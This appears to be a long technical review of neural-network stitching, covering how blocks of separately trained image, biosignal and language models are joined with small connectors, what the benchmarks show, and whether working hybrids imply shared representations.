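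The stitching layers are 1 × 1 convolutions or linear maps, and both networks stay frozen. Training uses one hospital's images and no labels. Guijt and colleagues run every image through the networks twice, once with the original activations and once with activations that may have passed through a stitching layer, and compare the two at the join and at later points. Matching the other network's activations only at the join would penalize some harmless errors. For example, if the target value is −1 and the stitching layer outputs −3, the squared error is 4, but both values become zero if the next step replaces negative numbers with zero. Training all the stitching layers between the first pair of networks took 54 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 47 when matching activations only at the join.

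To test plain splicing, in which stitched activations replace the original ones, they sampled hybrids with different numbers of joins switched on. The two training methods did about equally well with few joins, but with many, the hybrids trained by simple matching did much worse, while most of those trained by the new method performed close to the original networks. This is good evidence of compatibility, because an image's activations could pass back and forth between two frozen networks several times with little harm. However, the test covered only one pair of MRI networks and used only Leiden's images.

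Staying close to the original networks is not an improvement on them, and Guijt and colleagues wanted one. At a single matched pair of layers, they let each network continue from an average:

a′ = ½(a + S(b)),  b′ = ½(b + S′(a))

Here *a* and *b* are the two networks' own activations, S converts B's activations for use in A, and S′ does the reverse. Both networks then run to the end, and their predictions are averaged as in an ordinary ensemble.

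The ordinary ensemble helped on the smaller dataset of each pair but hurt on the larger one, because the network trained on less data made poor predictions there. The gap between the two networks was widest for polyps. On HyperKvasir's test images, the network trained on CVC-ClinicDB had a Dice score about 0.15 lower than the one trained on HyperKvasir. The Dice score is twice the area of overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas.

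Adding one well-placed pair of stitching layers largely repaired this. The best stitched ensembles performed almost as well as networks trained on the pooled data, or trained jointly by exchanging weights after every epoch. A badly placed pair made the ensemble worse. Joins in the first 20 positions brought no benefit, joins around 60% of the way through the network usually did best, and the last position was always the worst. The exception was CVC-ClinicDB, where later joins brought no gain. On a hospital's own data, most differences between the methods were small, even where they were statistically significant.

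Averaging is weaker evidence of compatibility than splicing, because half of what each network receives is still its own. If the stitching layer were perfect, S(b) would equal *a*, the average would also be *a*, and there would be no gain. The benefit must come from disagreement between the two networks, provided that the conversion is accurate enough for the disagreement to be meaningful. This may be why early joins had so little effect, as early layers have been the easiest to exchange throughout the stitching literature. The method also saves no computation, because both networks run in full.

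### Different kinds of signal

*BioX-Bridge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) joined models trained on different kinds of signals from the body: EEG from the brain, ECG from the heart, EMG from muscles, and PPG, which measures blood flow with light. Suppose there is a good model for detecting sleep from EEG, but only an ECG sensor is practical at home, and nobody has labelled any ECG recordings. The hybrid takes its early layers from a general ECG model and its later layers from the EEG sleep model. Only the connector, called a bridge, needs training, using unlabelled recordings of both signals made at the same time.

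A 1 × 1 map assumes that position 17 in one network corresponds to position 17 in the other. For two image models, both positions can be the same corner of the picture. The EEG model LaBraM represents a recording as 181 tokens with 200 numbers each, while the ECG model HuBERT-ECG uses 93 tokens with 512 numbers. Nothing pairs a particular EEG token with a particular ECG token. A linear map could connect every number in one table to every number in the other, but it would need

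181 × 200 × 93 × 512 ≈ 1.7 billion weights

which is almost 50 times as many as the two models have together.

The bridge gets around this in three steps, described here for a join from the EEG model to the ECG model:

1. Pool the 181 tokens into a single list of 200 numbers.
2. Multiply the list by two matrices, 200 × r and r × 93k, to get k mixing weights for each of the 93 tokens that the ECG model expects.
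3. Build each of those tokens as a weighted sum of k prototypes. A prototype is a list of 512 numbers, copied at the start from the ECG model's real activations and then adjusted in training.

The total is r(200 + 93k) + 512k weights. With r = 16 and k = 50, for example, that is 103,200, about as many as in a 1 × 1 map between the same widths.

After pooling, the bridge reduces the whole recording to r numbers. For a task with two answers, such as asleep or awake, even one number might be enough. The bridge could then pass on little more than its own prediction, which the prototypes could turn into activations typical of sleep or waking. A working bridge is therefore much weaker evidence of shared representations than a working stitching layer that carries hundreds of numbers at every position.

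#### Where to put the bridge

To position the bridge, Li and colleagues first run the labelled signal's model on the paired recordings and use its predictions as provisional labels. They then train a linear probe on each layer of the new signal's model to predict these labels, and start the bridge at the layer with the lowest error. The bridge ends at the layer of the labelled signal's model whose activations have the highest CKA with that starting layer. They train the bridge by matching the labelled signal's model's final activations, the kind of target that also worked best for early joins between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2.

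In a test on stress detection, going from PPG to ECG, this choice gave 52.0% balanced accuracy (the share of examples the model gets right in each category, averaged over the categories). Bridges at nine fixed combinations of first, middle and last layers averaged 48.3%. The position matters, but the best of the nine would have been a fairer comparison than their average, which is easier to beat.

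#### Results against distillation

The main alternative is to train the new signal's entire model by distillation, with the old signal's model as the teacher. The table gives balanced accuracy for the better of two distillation methods and for the bridge. Random guessing would score 33% on stress and 50% on both sleep and freezing of gait, a symptom of Parkinson's disease.

| Labelled signal → new signal | Task | Distillation | Bridge | Weaker supervised model | Weights in bridge |
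|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG → ECG | Sleep | 60.7% | 60.1% | 63.5% | 1.8 million |
| ECG → EEG | Sleep | 65.9% | 62.6% | 63.5% | 0.2 million |
| EEG → EMG | Freezing of gait | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 1.2 million |
| EMG → EEG | Freezing of gait | 68.5% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 0.7 million |
| ECG → PPG | Stress | 47.9% | 49.6% | 49.5% | 0.2 million |
| PPG → ECG | Stress | 50.9% | 52.0% | 49.5% | 0.4 million |

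The bridge performs about as well as distillation while training 88% to 99% fewer weights. It does better on both stress tasks and clearly worse on one sleep task. On weighted F1, a score that also penalises false alarms, it scores higher in all six comparisons, by at most 1.4 points. The gait data come from 12 patients and the stress data from 15 people, so small differences mean little.

Hybrids sometimes score much lower than the labelled signal's own model, but the join is not always the main cause. The EEG sleep model scores 80.1% on EEG, and the hybrid that reads ECG scores 60.1%. A supervised ECG model scores only 63.5%, so most of the 20-point loss occurs because ECG contains less information about sleep. Since either a less informative input signal or a weak model for the labelled signal can limit a hybrid's accuracy, the fifth column gives the accuracy of the weaker of the two supervised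 models for each pair of signals. In all six cases, the hybrid scores above this figure or within about 4 points of it.

The main comparison lacks a useful baseline, the probes that choose the bridge's starting point. These probes already predict the provisional labels from the new signal, without any of the other model's layers. If a probe did as well as the bridge, the borrowed later layers would add nothing.

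### Is connector size a measure of distance?

The table orders the joins by the size of the trained connector, as far as connectors of different forms can be compared. The borrowed blocks stayed frozen in every join.

| Join | Main difference | Connector | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks from two hospitals | Data | Two 1 × 1 or linear maps | Under an hour for all the joins, no labels |
| Swin-B → DeiT-S | Architecture | 0.22 million weights, including the classifier | 300 epochs with labels |
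| Two biosignal models | Kind of input | 0.1 to 1.8 million weights | About two hours in one case, no labels |
| DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 | Data and objective | About 2.1 million weights | Matching without labels, then task training |

Traft's connectors are more complex in form than a 1 × 1 map, but their bottleneck limits the number of weights.

Models that differ more don't always need more trained weights to connect them. Joining models trained on different kinds of signal took fewer trained weights than joining two image transformers of identical shape. The tasks explain much of this, because a cruder connector is enough when less information has to pass through it. The biosignal hybrids chose between two or three answers, while the image hybrids chose between 62 kinds of land use.

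Even within one study, the size of the bridge is a poor guide to how different the joined parts are. A 1 × 1 map from 512 numbers to 384 has 196,608 weights whether the blocks on either side fit well or badly. In *ReStNet*, three hybrids of Swin-B and DeiT-S each had 0.22 million trained weights, but their accuracy differed by up to 5.7 points. The more accurate ones kept more of Swin-B. In the stress test from PPG to ECG, Li and colleagues replaced HuBERT-ECG with a larger ECG model. The signals were as different as before, but the bridge shrank from 0.4 to 0.11 million weights and accuracy rose from 52.0% to 58.8%.

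Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched models trained on other tasks and other kinds of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. If even noise can be stitched in, joining two networks with a small connector doesn't prove that they are similar.

The studies differ too much to show whether joining parts gets steadily harder as they become less alike. Traft's work is the best sign that it gets harder at all, since joins between distant layers needed more complex connectors, but the skipped layers may be the reason. A proper measurement would fix the target network, the task and the acceptable loss of accuracy, then find the smallest connector that stays within that loss. Repeating the search with source networks that differ from the target in only one respect, such as seed, data, architecture or kind of input, would put these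 differences on a common scale.

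## Can language models be reassembled in the same way?

Engineers have joined blocks of language models with linear maps much like those that work for images, but text makes the joins harder to build and their quality harder to judge. Most of the hybrids described so far give one answer for each image or recording, whereas a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next.

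### What text adds to the problem

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the model's last layer gives a probability for every token on that list. Different models may use different vocabularies. One tokenizer might cut "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and another into "unbel", "iev" and "able". The activations at the second position then belong to different pieces of text, so one can't pair them position by position to compute a least-squares map.

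The key-value (KV) cache also complicates reassembly. For each token, a self-attention layer computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that it uses again for every later token. The cache stores them so that the model doesn't have to process the whole text again at each step. In a fixed hybrid, the target's blocks fill their own cache from the stitching layer's output. This works, but any conversion error stays in the cache and affects all the text that follows. If a server switches to different blocks halfway through an answer, the new blocks have no keys and values for the text so far.

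Errors can also build up in the generated text. Suppose a hybrid makes a fatal mistake on one token in a thousand, at random. It gets a one-token answer right 99.9% of the time but has only a 37% chance of producing 1,000 tokens without a fatal mistake. Real models can sometimes recover from a mistake, so this exaggerates the problem, but a short test can easily miss a small loss of quality per token.

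### Models with a common ancestor

The easiest language models to combine are fine-tuned versions of one base model. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so both versions keep nearly the same features in the same order. Developers can average their weights, or stack layers from one version on layers from the other, often without a stitching layer. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) note in *NinaXander* that such methods assume identical or compatible weights. Their examples include model soups, which average several fine-tuned models, and evolutionary model merging, which searches automatically for good ways to combine models. The compatibility comes from the shared pretraining, so a successful merge is not evidence about whether independently trained networks are compatible.

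*Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) describes direct merging of weights between model families as ill-defined. Even when two models have weights of the same shape, the same position in each can hold unrelated features. Developers can instead train one model to imitate several others, while a stitched hybrid keeps the weights separate and runs only part of each model.

The KLAS experiment on language models joined the first blocks of Llama 3.2 1B to the last blocks of Llama 3.2 3B. Meta made both models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (removing some of its weights) and then training the smaller models partly on the outputs of larger Llamas. The two models are therefore related, but less alike than two fine-tuned copies of the same model.

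Sanyal and colleagues chose the joins by comparing next-token predictions from linear probes, and tested this method against ESTA's layer-count rule. They fine-tuned every hybrid for ten epochs on 60% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and tested it on the rest. ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of consecutive words.

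| Method | Weights (billions) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-count rule | 1.6 | 0.576 | 0.304 |
| KLAS | 1.4 | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| Layer-count rule | 2.7 | 0.631 | 0.353 |
| KLAS | 2.6 | 0.645 | 0.379 |

KLAS did slightly better with slightly smaller hybrids, but there are no scores for the intact 1B and 3B models after the same fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether joining them helped or hurt. ROUGE is also a poor measure of truth. If the reference is "Bats are not blind", the answer "Bats are blind" gets a ROUGE-1 F1 score of 0.86, because it contains three of the reference's four words and no others. The training examples came from the same benchmark, so part of each score may reflect how well the hybrid learned the style of the reference answers.

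### StitchLLM's frozen blocks

Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the borrowed blocks frozen in *StitchLLM*, so their hybrids are better evidence of compatibility. They joined models of different sizes within the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. For Llama 2, the smallest model was TinyLlama 1.1B, which another group trained separately with Llama 2's design and tokenizer, so it is more independent of Meta's Llama 2 models than the family name suggests. The Llama 3 models are less independent, because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning the same 8B model that the hybrids use.

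The stitching layer is a single linear map. From Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 1B, it turns 4,096 numbers per token into 2,048, which takes 8.4 million weights. Hu and colleagues trained it to predict the next token in C4, a collection of web text. Training took about 2,000 steps and 2 to 6 GPU hours, depending on the widths. They placed a possible join after every layer of the larger model, 112 joins for Llama 2 and 92 for Llama 3. They apparently meant each join to continue at the same relative depth in the smaller model, but the paper's formula inverts the ratio of the two depths.

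#### Large models first

Hybrids that started with the larger model consistently did better than those that started with the smaller one. When the head came from the small model, the hybrid was never more accurate than the small model alone, however capable the tail was. SN-Net and KLAS join small to large, but both then fine-tune the reused blocks, so the tail can adapt to poorer input. *ReStNet*, which also froze its blocks, found that starting with the stronger network worked better.

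Even with the larger model first, many hybrids were not worth keeping. Of the 40 large-to-small candidates for Llama 2 13B and 7B, 20 remained after a greedy selection rule and a filter that kept only hybrids with accuracy between those of the two parents.

#### A jump in accuracy

As the hybrid took more layers from the larger model, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, stayed low over one range of joins and then jumped. For Llama 2 13B, the jump came at block 15 of 40. In the Llama 3 family it came much later, and joins over roughly the first 70% of the larger model's depth gave poor hybrids. Qwen 2.5 had two boundaries, at blocks 7 and 47 of 64 in the 32B model.

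Hu and colleagues present stitching as a way to fill the gaps between model sizes. A jump in accuracy makes it less useful for this, because on each side of the jump, most positions give nearly the same accuracy while using different amounts of memory.

It also raises doubts about how much the tail contributes. The larger model's middle layers may largely determine its answer. Once the head includes those layers, the stitching layer and the small tail may only convert that answer into the letter A, B, C or D. Hu and colleagues found that stitching gave a more stable balance between accuracy and memory than leaving out all the later blocks. A stronger control would give the shortened model its own trained linear map to the output. If the shortened model then did as well as the hybrid, the tail would be adding little.

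When connecting Llama 3.1 8B to 3B, Hu and colleagues also tried a larger connector, replacing the linear map with three linear maps separated by a non-linear step. This increased the number of trained weights from 12.6 million to 38.8 million. MMLU accuracy improved overall and rose more smoothly. The single linear map was therefore partly limiting these hybrids, although the larger connector could also have learned some of the processing that the hybrids skip.

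#### Across families

When Hu and colleagues joined Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.2 1B instead of TinyLlama, accuracy fell substantially. They attribute the drop to structural differences between the blocks and restrict their system to joins within a family. But the vocabularies also differ. TinyLlama and Llama 2 share a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, while Llama 3.2 uses one of about 128,000. Since both the tokenizer and the trained blocks changed, either could have caused the loss.

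### Serving the hybrids

StitchLLM is also designed to handle sudden bursts of requests. In the Microsoft Azure cloud records that Hu and colleagues used, the load could rise from 1 request to 68 within a minute. A common response is to send some requests to a smaller model at busy times. StitchLLM can instead keep the large model's early blocks and change only the later ones. The table compares the two approaches on two graphics cards.

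| | Llama 2, whole models | Llama 2, StitchLLM | Llama 3, whole models | Llama 3, StitchLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 30% | 38% | 39.7% | 42.7% |
| Time to first token | 112 ms | 101.6 ms | 99 ms | 91 ms |
| Average weights used | 12.29 billion | 10.75 billion | 5.96 billion | 5.07 billion |

StitchLLM increased throughput by a factor of 1.71 and reduced the 95th-percentile completion time for requests by 33.5%. The paper's introduction reports that the first token arrived 18% faster, but the table gives 8% to 9%.

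The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the score reported for whole models, 39.7%, is lower than the paper's other results imply. Elsewhere in the paper, Llama 3's 1B and 8B models score 33% and 67% on MMLU. A mixture of those two that averages 5.96 billion weights should score about 57%, and including the 3B model would raise that figure. Different prompts could explain the gap, or requests that failed under load may have counted as wrong. The serving test also measures scheduling and memory use along with the quality of the joins, so it provides little evidence about compatibility.

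Moving a conversation to another graphics card also requires moving its KV cache. The new card can recompute the keys and values, but only from the beginning, because each token's entries depend on the tokens before it. Copying can go in any order. StitchLLM therefore recomputes from the start while copying from the end, and stops when the two meet. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, and the card can recompute three per millisecond and copy two. Recomputing everything would take 333 milliseconds and copying everything would take 500, but doing both at once takes 200.

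Copying cached keys and values helps only when the same block continues on another card. A different block computes its own keys and values, often of another width, so it must first process the earlier text. Sanyal and colleagues leave the choice of blocks with compatible caches to future work.

### Joining models with different tokenizers

*Generalization from Starvation* (Baek, Li and Tegmark, 2024) offers some evidence that language models can be joined even when their tokenizers differ. Baek, Li and Tegmark stitched Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, OPT models with 1.3 to 6.7 billion, and one pair from different developers, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained only a linear map, using next-token prediction on the Pile, a large collection of English text.

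For the mixed pair, the hybrid takes in the source's tokens and predicts the target's. At each position, the correct answer is the first token the target's tokenizer would produce from the remaining text, so the method never needs to match the two token sequences position by position. In the earlier example, the text remaining after the source's token "un" begins with "believable". If the target's tokenizer splits that into "bel", "iev" and "able", the hybrid has to predict "bel".

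Over a range of join positions, the hybrids had slightly worse test loss than the original models. The loss is minus the average logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, so lower is better. If the loss rises by 0.1, the typical probability falls by about 10%. Baek and colleagues compare each hybrid with the average loss of its parents, which is a lenient standard when the parents differ in size. If the smaller parent had a loss of 2.4 and the larger a loss of 2.0, a hybrid at 2.2 would match the average but be clearly worse than the larger parent.

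They also varied the position of each side of the join separately:

- The embedding layer, which turns each token into its first list of numbers, was extremely hard to connect to any other part of a model.
- Middle layers connected reasonably well to many other positions.
- Loss rose again when the join involved late layers, where models seem to concentrate on predicting the next token.

Some middle layers could even pass their output to very early layers of another model. One hybrid ran layers 0 to 15 of Pythia-410M and then layers 2 to 23 of Pythia-1.4B. Nearly all of the second model then processed the text again, so the two layers at the join needn't represent it similarly. Baek and colleagues conclude that the middle layers still contain information about individual tokens, which a linear map can recover.

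The Mistral and Llama hybrid is the most surprising result, because StitchLLM's join across families did badly. However, Baek and colleagues joined two models of similar size, while Hu and colleagues joined a 7B model to a 1B model. The two studies also used different measures, and a hybrid may predict ordinary words well but still do badly on exam questions. Testing the Mistral and Llama hybrid on MMLU would show whether the two results conflict.

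### A transformer joined to a recurrent network

Kotama and colleagues changed the architecture but kept the tokenizer. They joined Tulu-Pythia-6.9b, a transformer, to RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent network, and froze both models. A recurrent network summarises the earlier text in a fixed-size state, so it needs no growing KV cache. An earlier system called Manticore also mixed a transformer with a different kind of sequence model, but its developers fine-tuned the whole hybrid.

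The two models were a favourable choice in other respects. Both have 32 blocks and represent each token with 4,096 numbers. Their base versions were trained on the Pile, and their later instruction training also seems to have used some of the same datasets. On the scale of independence, they belong with models that share data but differ in design.

Instead of training a connector for every join, they trained one adapter for all 32 layers. For each model, an encoder E converts activations into a shared form and a decoder D converts them back. With A for RWKV and B for Pythia, the training error is, in simplified form,

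error = ‖D_A(z_A) − x_A‖² + ‖D_B(z_B) − x_B‖² + λ‖z_A − z_B‖²

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' activations for the same token at the same layer, rescaled to a common range, and z_A and z_B are their encoded forms. The first two terms reward accurate reconstruction within each model. The third, weighted by λ, pulls the two encoded forms together. To go from Pythia to RWKV, the hybrid uses Pythia's encoder and then RWKV's decoder.

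This training uses no correct answers and no next-token loss, so the adapter can't learn to answer questions directly. The resulting hybrids are therefore clearer evidence of matching activations than StitchLLM's. These hybrids answered multiple-choice questions, and the samples that Kotama and colleagues examined were grammatical.

The hybrid with the best trade-off combined Pythia's first 5 blocks with RWKV's last 27. At 16 bits per number, Pythia's full KV cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, or just over 1 GB for 2,048 tokens. Keeping 5 of Pythia's 32 layers cuts the cache by 84.4%, and the hybrid's accuracy didn't differ significantly from RWKV's. But RWKV alone needs no KV cache, so the hybrid has little practical advantage. Only one hybrid significantly beat RWKV, on a set of science questions called SciQ, and none matched Pythia's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

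The hybrids' language modelling became sharply worse on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles outside the adapter's training domain. The match between the two models' activations was therefore good enough for some questions but didn't carry over well to other text. Baek and colleagues trained their stitching layers and tested their hybrids on the same collection, the Pile, so their loss figures couldn't have revealed this kind of weakness.

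### Assembling blocks on many devices

The most varied set of language models comes from Zhan, Li and Xu (2025), in *AssyLLM*. Their system is for federated learning, and adapts a model to text that stays on many phones or small computers. Fine-tuning Llama-7B can take more than 40 GB of memory, while most such devices have 4 to 16 GB. AssyLLM avoids most of this cost by choosing among pretrained blocks. The process has four steps:

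1. Split several pretrained models into blocks.
2. On each device, run combinations of blocks on the local text and score how well they fit.
3. Send the selected blocks to a server.
4. Combine the devices' selections into one model.

AssyLLM's compatibility score is a weighted combination of CKA and a measure based on KL divergence. Unlike KLAS, which applies KL divergence to a probe's predictions, AssyLLM applies it to the distributions of the activations, so it needs no labels. An adapter then converts one block's output to the next block's width and uses attention to bring the two representations closer. The adapters get some light fine-tuning, so assembly still involves some training.

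Zhan and colleagues used blocks from Llama-7B, Vicuna-7B, OPT-6.7B, BERT and RoBERTa. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama, so their compatibility comes from their shared training. BERT and RoBERTa differ more from the others. They learned to fill in missing words, and their attention runs in both directions. A new word therefore changes the activations of earlier words, so an ordinary KV cache can't be used. This matters less when a model only has to choose an answer to a given question.

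Zhan and colleagues report accuracy up to 18.26% higher than with traditional methods, training up to 30 times as fast, and memory use up to 92% lower. But much of the accuracy gain may come from including more devices. In their simulation, 90% of the devices didn't have enough memory to fine-tune Llama-7B, so the traditional methods learned from much less data. To show that the blocks themselves fit well, one would have to give every method the same data and report which models supplied the blocks of the best hybrids.

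### Would the tests reveal damage to reasoning?

The quality tests were mostly short, and few of them required a hybrid to continue from its own output.

| Hybrids | Borrowed blocks | Quality tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Fine-tuned with the hybrid | Word overlap with reference answers |
| StitchLLM | Frozen | MMLU, BoolQ, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and Winogrande |
| Pythia, OPT, Mistral and Llama | Frozen | Next-token loss and sample sentences |
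| RWKV and Pythia | Frozen | Multiple-choice questions, WikiText and sample text |
| AssyLLM | Pretrained blocks with tuned adapters | BoolQ, PIQA and OBQA |

All of StitchLLM's and AssyLLM's benchmarks offer a fixed choice of answers. They can reveal lost knowledge, but a model can usually answer by giving the right option a higher probability than the others, without writing out any reasoning. Guessing also scores 50% on BoolQ, PIQA and Winogrande, so even a badly damaged hybrid can seem to work.

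Next-token loss covers longer text, but at every position the model is given the correct earlier words, so its own mistakes never become part of the input. The average also includes many easy tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, so it can be low even when the loss is high on the few tokens where a calculation or an argument could go wrong.

Sample sentences show whether a hybrid can still write grammatically, but they aren't reliable evidence of whether joining the models damaged their factual knowledge. One Pythia hybrid fluently described functional MRI as a way of making images of the heart, although it is mainly used to study the brain. Without the parent models' answers to the same prompt, we can't tell whether the join caused the error or a small Pythia model would have made it anyway.

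A better test would be to give each hybrid and both its parents the same multi-step mathematics problems, have them write out their working, and check the final answers. Sorting the problems by solution length would distinguish general damage from errors that accumulate over many steps. If a hybrid did about as well as its parents on two-step problems but much worse on twenty-step ones, it would have a fault that none of the scores in the table could show.

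## Does a working hybrid show that two networks represent the same things?

Even if a hybrid passes every engineering test, the tests may not show why it works. Three explanations have good evidence behind them, and each fits different results.

### Three explanations for a working hybrid

One explanation is that the two networks share their representations, up to a simple map. Bansal and colleagues call this the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. In this scenario, successful networks learn roughly the same internal features, even when their starting weights, data or objectives differ. In the opposite "snowflakes" scenario, each trained network's internals fit no other network. Bansal and colleagues' frozen ResNets lost only a few points when joined, and sources trained on more data, for longer or at greater width improved the target. One would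 expect this if better networks learn better versions of the same features.

A hybrid may also work because the stitching layer translates between the two networks. The source only has to separate the categories, and the layer then maps each category's activations to ones that the target's tail classifies correctly. The two networks needn't rely on the same evidence. A source that recognises taxis by colour could feed a target that recognises them by shape, as long as the layer maps the source's activations for "yellow" to ones that the tail classifies as a taxi.

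The blocks may also barely fit together at first and only provide a good starting point, with later training creating the fit. The clearest case is DeRy's smallest hybrid, which hardly worked until training could change every weight.

| | Shared representations | Translation | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen blocks | Work with little loss | Work if the source separates the categories | Work badly |
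| Small linear stitching layer | Works even when fitted without labels | Works, but may need training on the task | Isn't enough until the blocks change too |
| Unrelated models | Fit if both are good, best at similar depths | Can fit at very different depths | Fit after enough training |

Shared representations, translation by the stitching layer, and later training would each lead to good accuracy after full fine-tuning, so that result can't distinguish them. If the hybrid is accurate with its blocks frozen, later training is a less likely explanation, unless the stitching layer is large enough to learn much of the task. Shared representations and translation are much harder to tell apart, because both would let frozen blocks work with a small trained layer.

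### What task training does to the activations

Balogh and Jelasity compared two ways of fitting a stitching layer that consists of a linear map plus a constant. Direct matching uses the least-squares map, which they computed from 100 images. Task training starts from that map and adjusts it for 30 epochs. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start, and used both methods to look for matching layers.

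Each layer should be most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer at the same position in another network of the same design. The table shows how often each measure identified the right layer. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time for the ResNets, which have eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have twelve.

| Measure of similarity | One ResNet | One transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
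|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid's accuracy after task training | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Hybrid's accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Size of the direct map's error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |

Task training failed often even within one network, where the stitching layer starts as a perfect copy and needs no training. The test is a little harsh because it counts only the highest score, so when several joins reach about the same accuracy, chance decides which one comes first. But such ties are also a reason not to measure similarity by accuracy, since joins between distant layers can score as high as a join between a layer and itself. Hernandez and colleagues had already found that distant layers often join with high accuracy.

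Balogh and Jelasity suspected that task training produces activations that the target never receives in normal operation. Suppose the tail outputs "cat" whenever a feature is above 1, and the feature normally lies between 0 and 3. A stitching layer that outputs 50 for every cat gets every cat right. Training with cross-entropy encourages such large values, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the right answer rises.

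To check, they trained a detector for each layer. This is a separate network that learns to distinguish the target's activations for CIFAR-10 images from its activations for unrelated images. The detector gives each set of activations an energy,

E = −ln Σ exp(zₖ)

where zₖ is the detector's raw output for category k. Outputs of 8, 0 and 0 give an energy of about −8.0, while 1, 1 and 1 give −2.1. Familiar activations have low energy. Balogh and Jelasity then calculated how often a stitched set of activations had higher energy than a normal one. A result of 0.5 means that the detector can't tell them apart, and 1 means that it separates them completely.

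After task training, the result was close to 1 for most joins, although the hybrids were usually very accurate. It was high even for some layers joined to themselves. After direct matching, only inaccurate hybrids had abnormal activations.

A detector can react to differences that don't matter to the tail, so activations it flags as abnormal aren't necessarily meaningless. The detectors also covered only small CIFAR-10 classifiers. Still, the results make a hybrid's accuracy weaker evidence of similar representations when its stitching layer was trained on the task, as it was in ReStNet and in DeRy's frozen hybrids.

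### Joining networks that use different evidence

Smith and colleagues tested translation directly by controlling the information each network could learn from. The target network learned to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so only shape was useful. One source network learned to identify the background colour behind a random digit. Another trained on plain coloured squares with no digits.

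The researchers froze both networks and trained a 1 × 1 stitching layer with a normalisation step on each side. The training images gave each digit its own background colour, so shape or colour alone was enough to classify the digit. The table gives accuracy on such images for networks joined before the first residual block.

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact shape network | 97.8% |
| Shape network joined to itself | 99.5% |
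| Source trained on colours behind random digits | 99.9% |
| Source trained on plain colours | 99.9% |

The colour networks were fully compatible with the shape network by the usual criterion, as they were at the four later joins. The self-stitched network also gained 1.7 points, so a hybrid can beat its target without having a better source.

The early layers of a colour network might still pass on the digit's shape, even if the network never used it. Smith and colleagues therefore trained and tested the stitching layer on plain coloured squares instead of digits, with a target that had been trained on greyscale digits and scored 99.0%. The hybrid reached 100% at every join. No shape information could reach the target, so the layer must have learned to turn red, for example, into activations that the tail classifies as a 0.

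They also replaced the source with random noise. For each category, they drew one random set of activations and made many noisy copies of it. They then stitched these clusters into a frozen ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which classifies 76.1% of real images correctly. Accuracy was below 5% at the first two joins, 96.6% at the third and 100% at the rest.

Linear algebra explains the last of these joins. ResNet-50 ends with 2,048 numbers per image, and 1,000 random cluster centres in that space are almost certain to be linearly independent. Let the rows of C be the centres, and the rows of B any activations that the classifier labels correctly. Then M = C⁺B gives CM = B exactly, so the linear map M sends every centre to a correctly labelled activation, whatever the centres represent.

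In another experiment, Smith and colleagues joined a digit classifier to itself and shifted every training label by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. Joins at later layers still worked. The network has to represent 7s and 8s differently to distinguish them, yet the stitching layer could map its representation of a 7 to that of an 8. This supports their view that stitching succeeds when the source's activations form well-separated clusters, regardless of what the clusters represent.

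Their birdsong result is weaker evidence of shared representations than its accuracy suggests. They passed an ImageNet network's activations for ten kinds of photograph into a network trained to recognise ten birds from their songs. The hybrid reached 88.4% when the join came just before the last linear layer, but only 15.4% to 75.6% at earlier joins. The bird network reached 78.0% on its own task. At the last join, the bird network contributes only a single matrix W, so the hybrid's outputs are WSh, where h is the ImageNet network's activations and S is the stitching matrix. For any linear classifier V, setting S = W⁺V, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, gives WS = V, provided that the rows of W are linearly independent. A random W would work equally well, so this join doesn't test what the bird network has learned.

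Some pairs also failed to work together. A network trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose images have lost their usual textures, reached at most 49.2% accuracy when joined to an ordinary ImageNet network. Smith and colleagues suspect that the first network didn't separate its categories well enough.

The controlled experiments show that translation can produce a working hybrid, but not that it explains most engineers' hybrids, because ten colours are far easier to separate than 1,000 kinds of object. Hernandez and colleagues argue that two representations which serve the same purpose must encode similar information in some sense. That may be similar enough for an engineer whose images never change. But if someone recolours the backgrounds, a hybrid that feeds a colour source into a shape target will make mistakes that the original shape network would have avoided.

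### Does matching activations solve the problem?

Direct matching doesn't rule out translation, although it looked much safer than task training in Balogh and Jelasity's tests. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a source network on CIFAR-10 images to which they had added a pixel whose colour indicated the category. The source scored only slightly above chance on ordinary images, so it had learned little except the pixel. They joined it to a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested the hybrid on images with the pixel. Every method of fitting the stitching layer, including direct matching, made the two networks look similar at the deeper joins.

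Their remedy tests whether the two networks ignore the same differences between images:

1. Record the source's activations at the join for a training image x.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the source's activations are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
3. Train the stitching layer on x′, using the target's own response to x′ as the goal.
4. Test the hybrid on normal test images.

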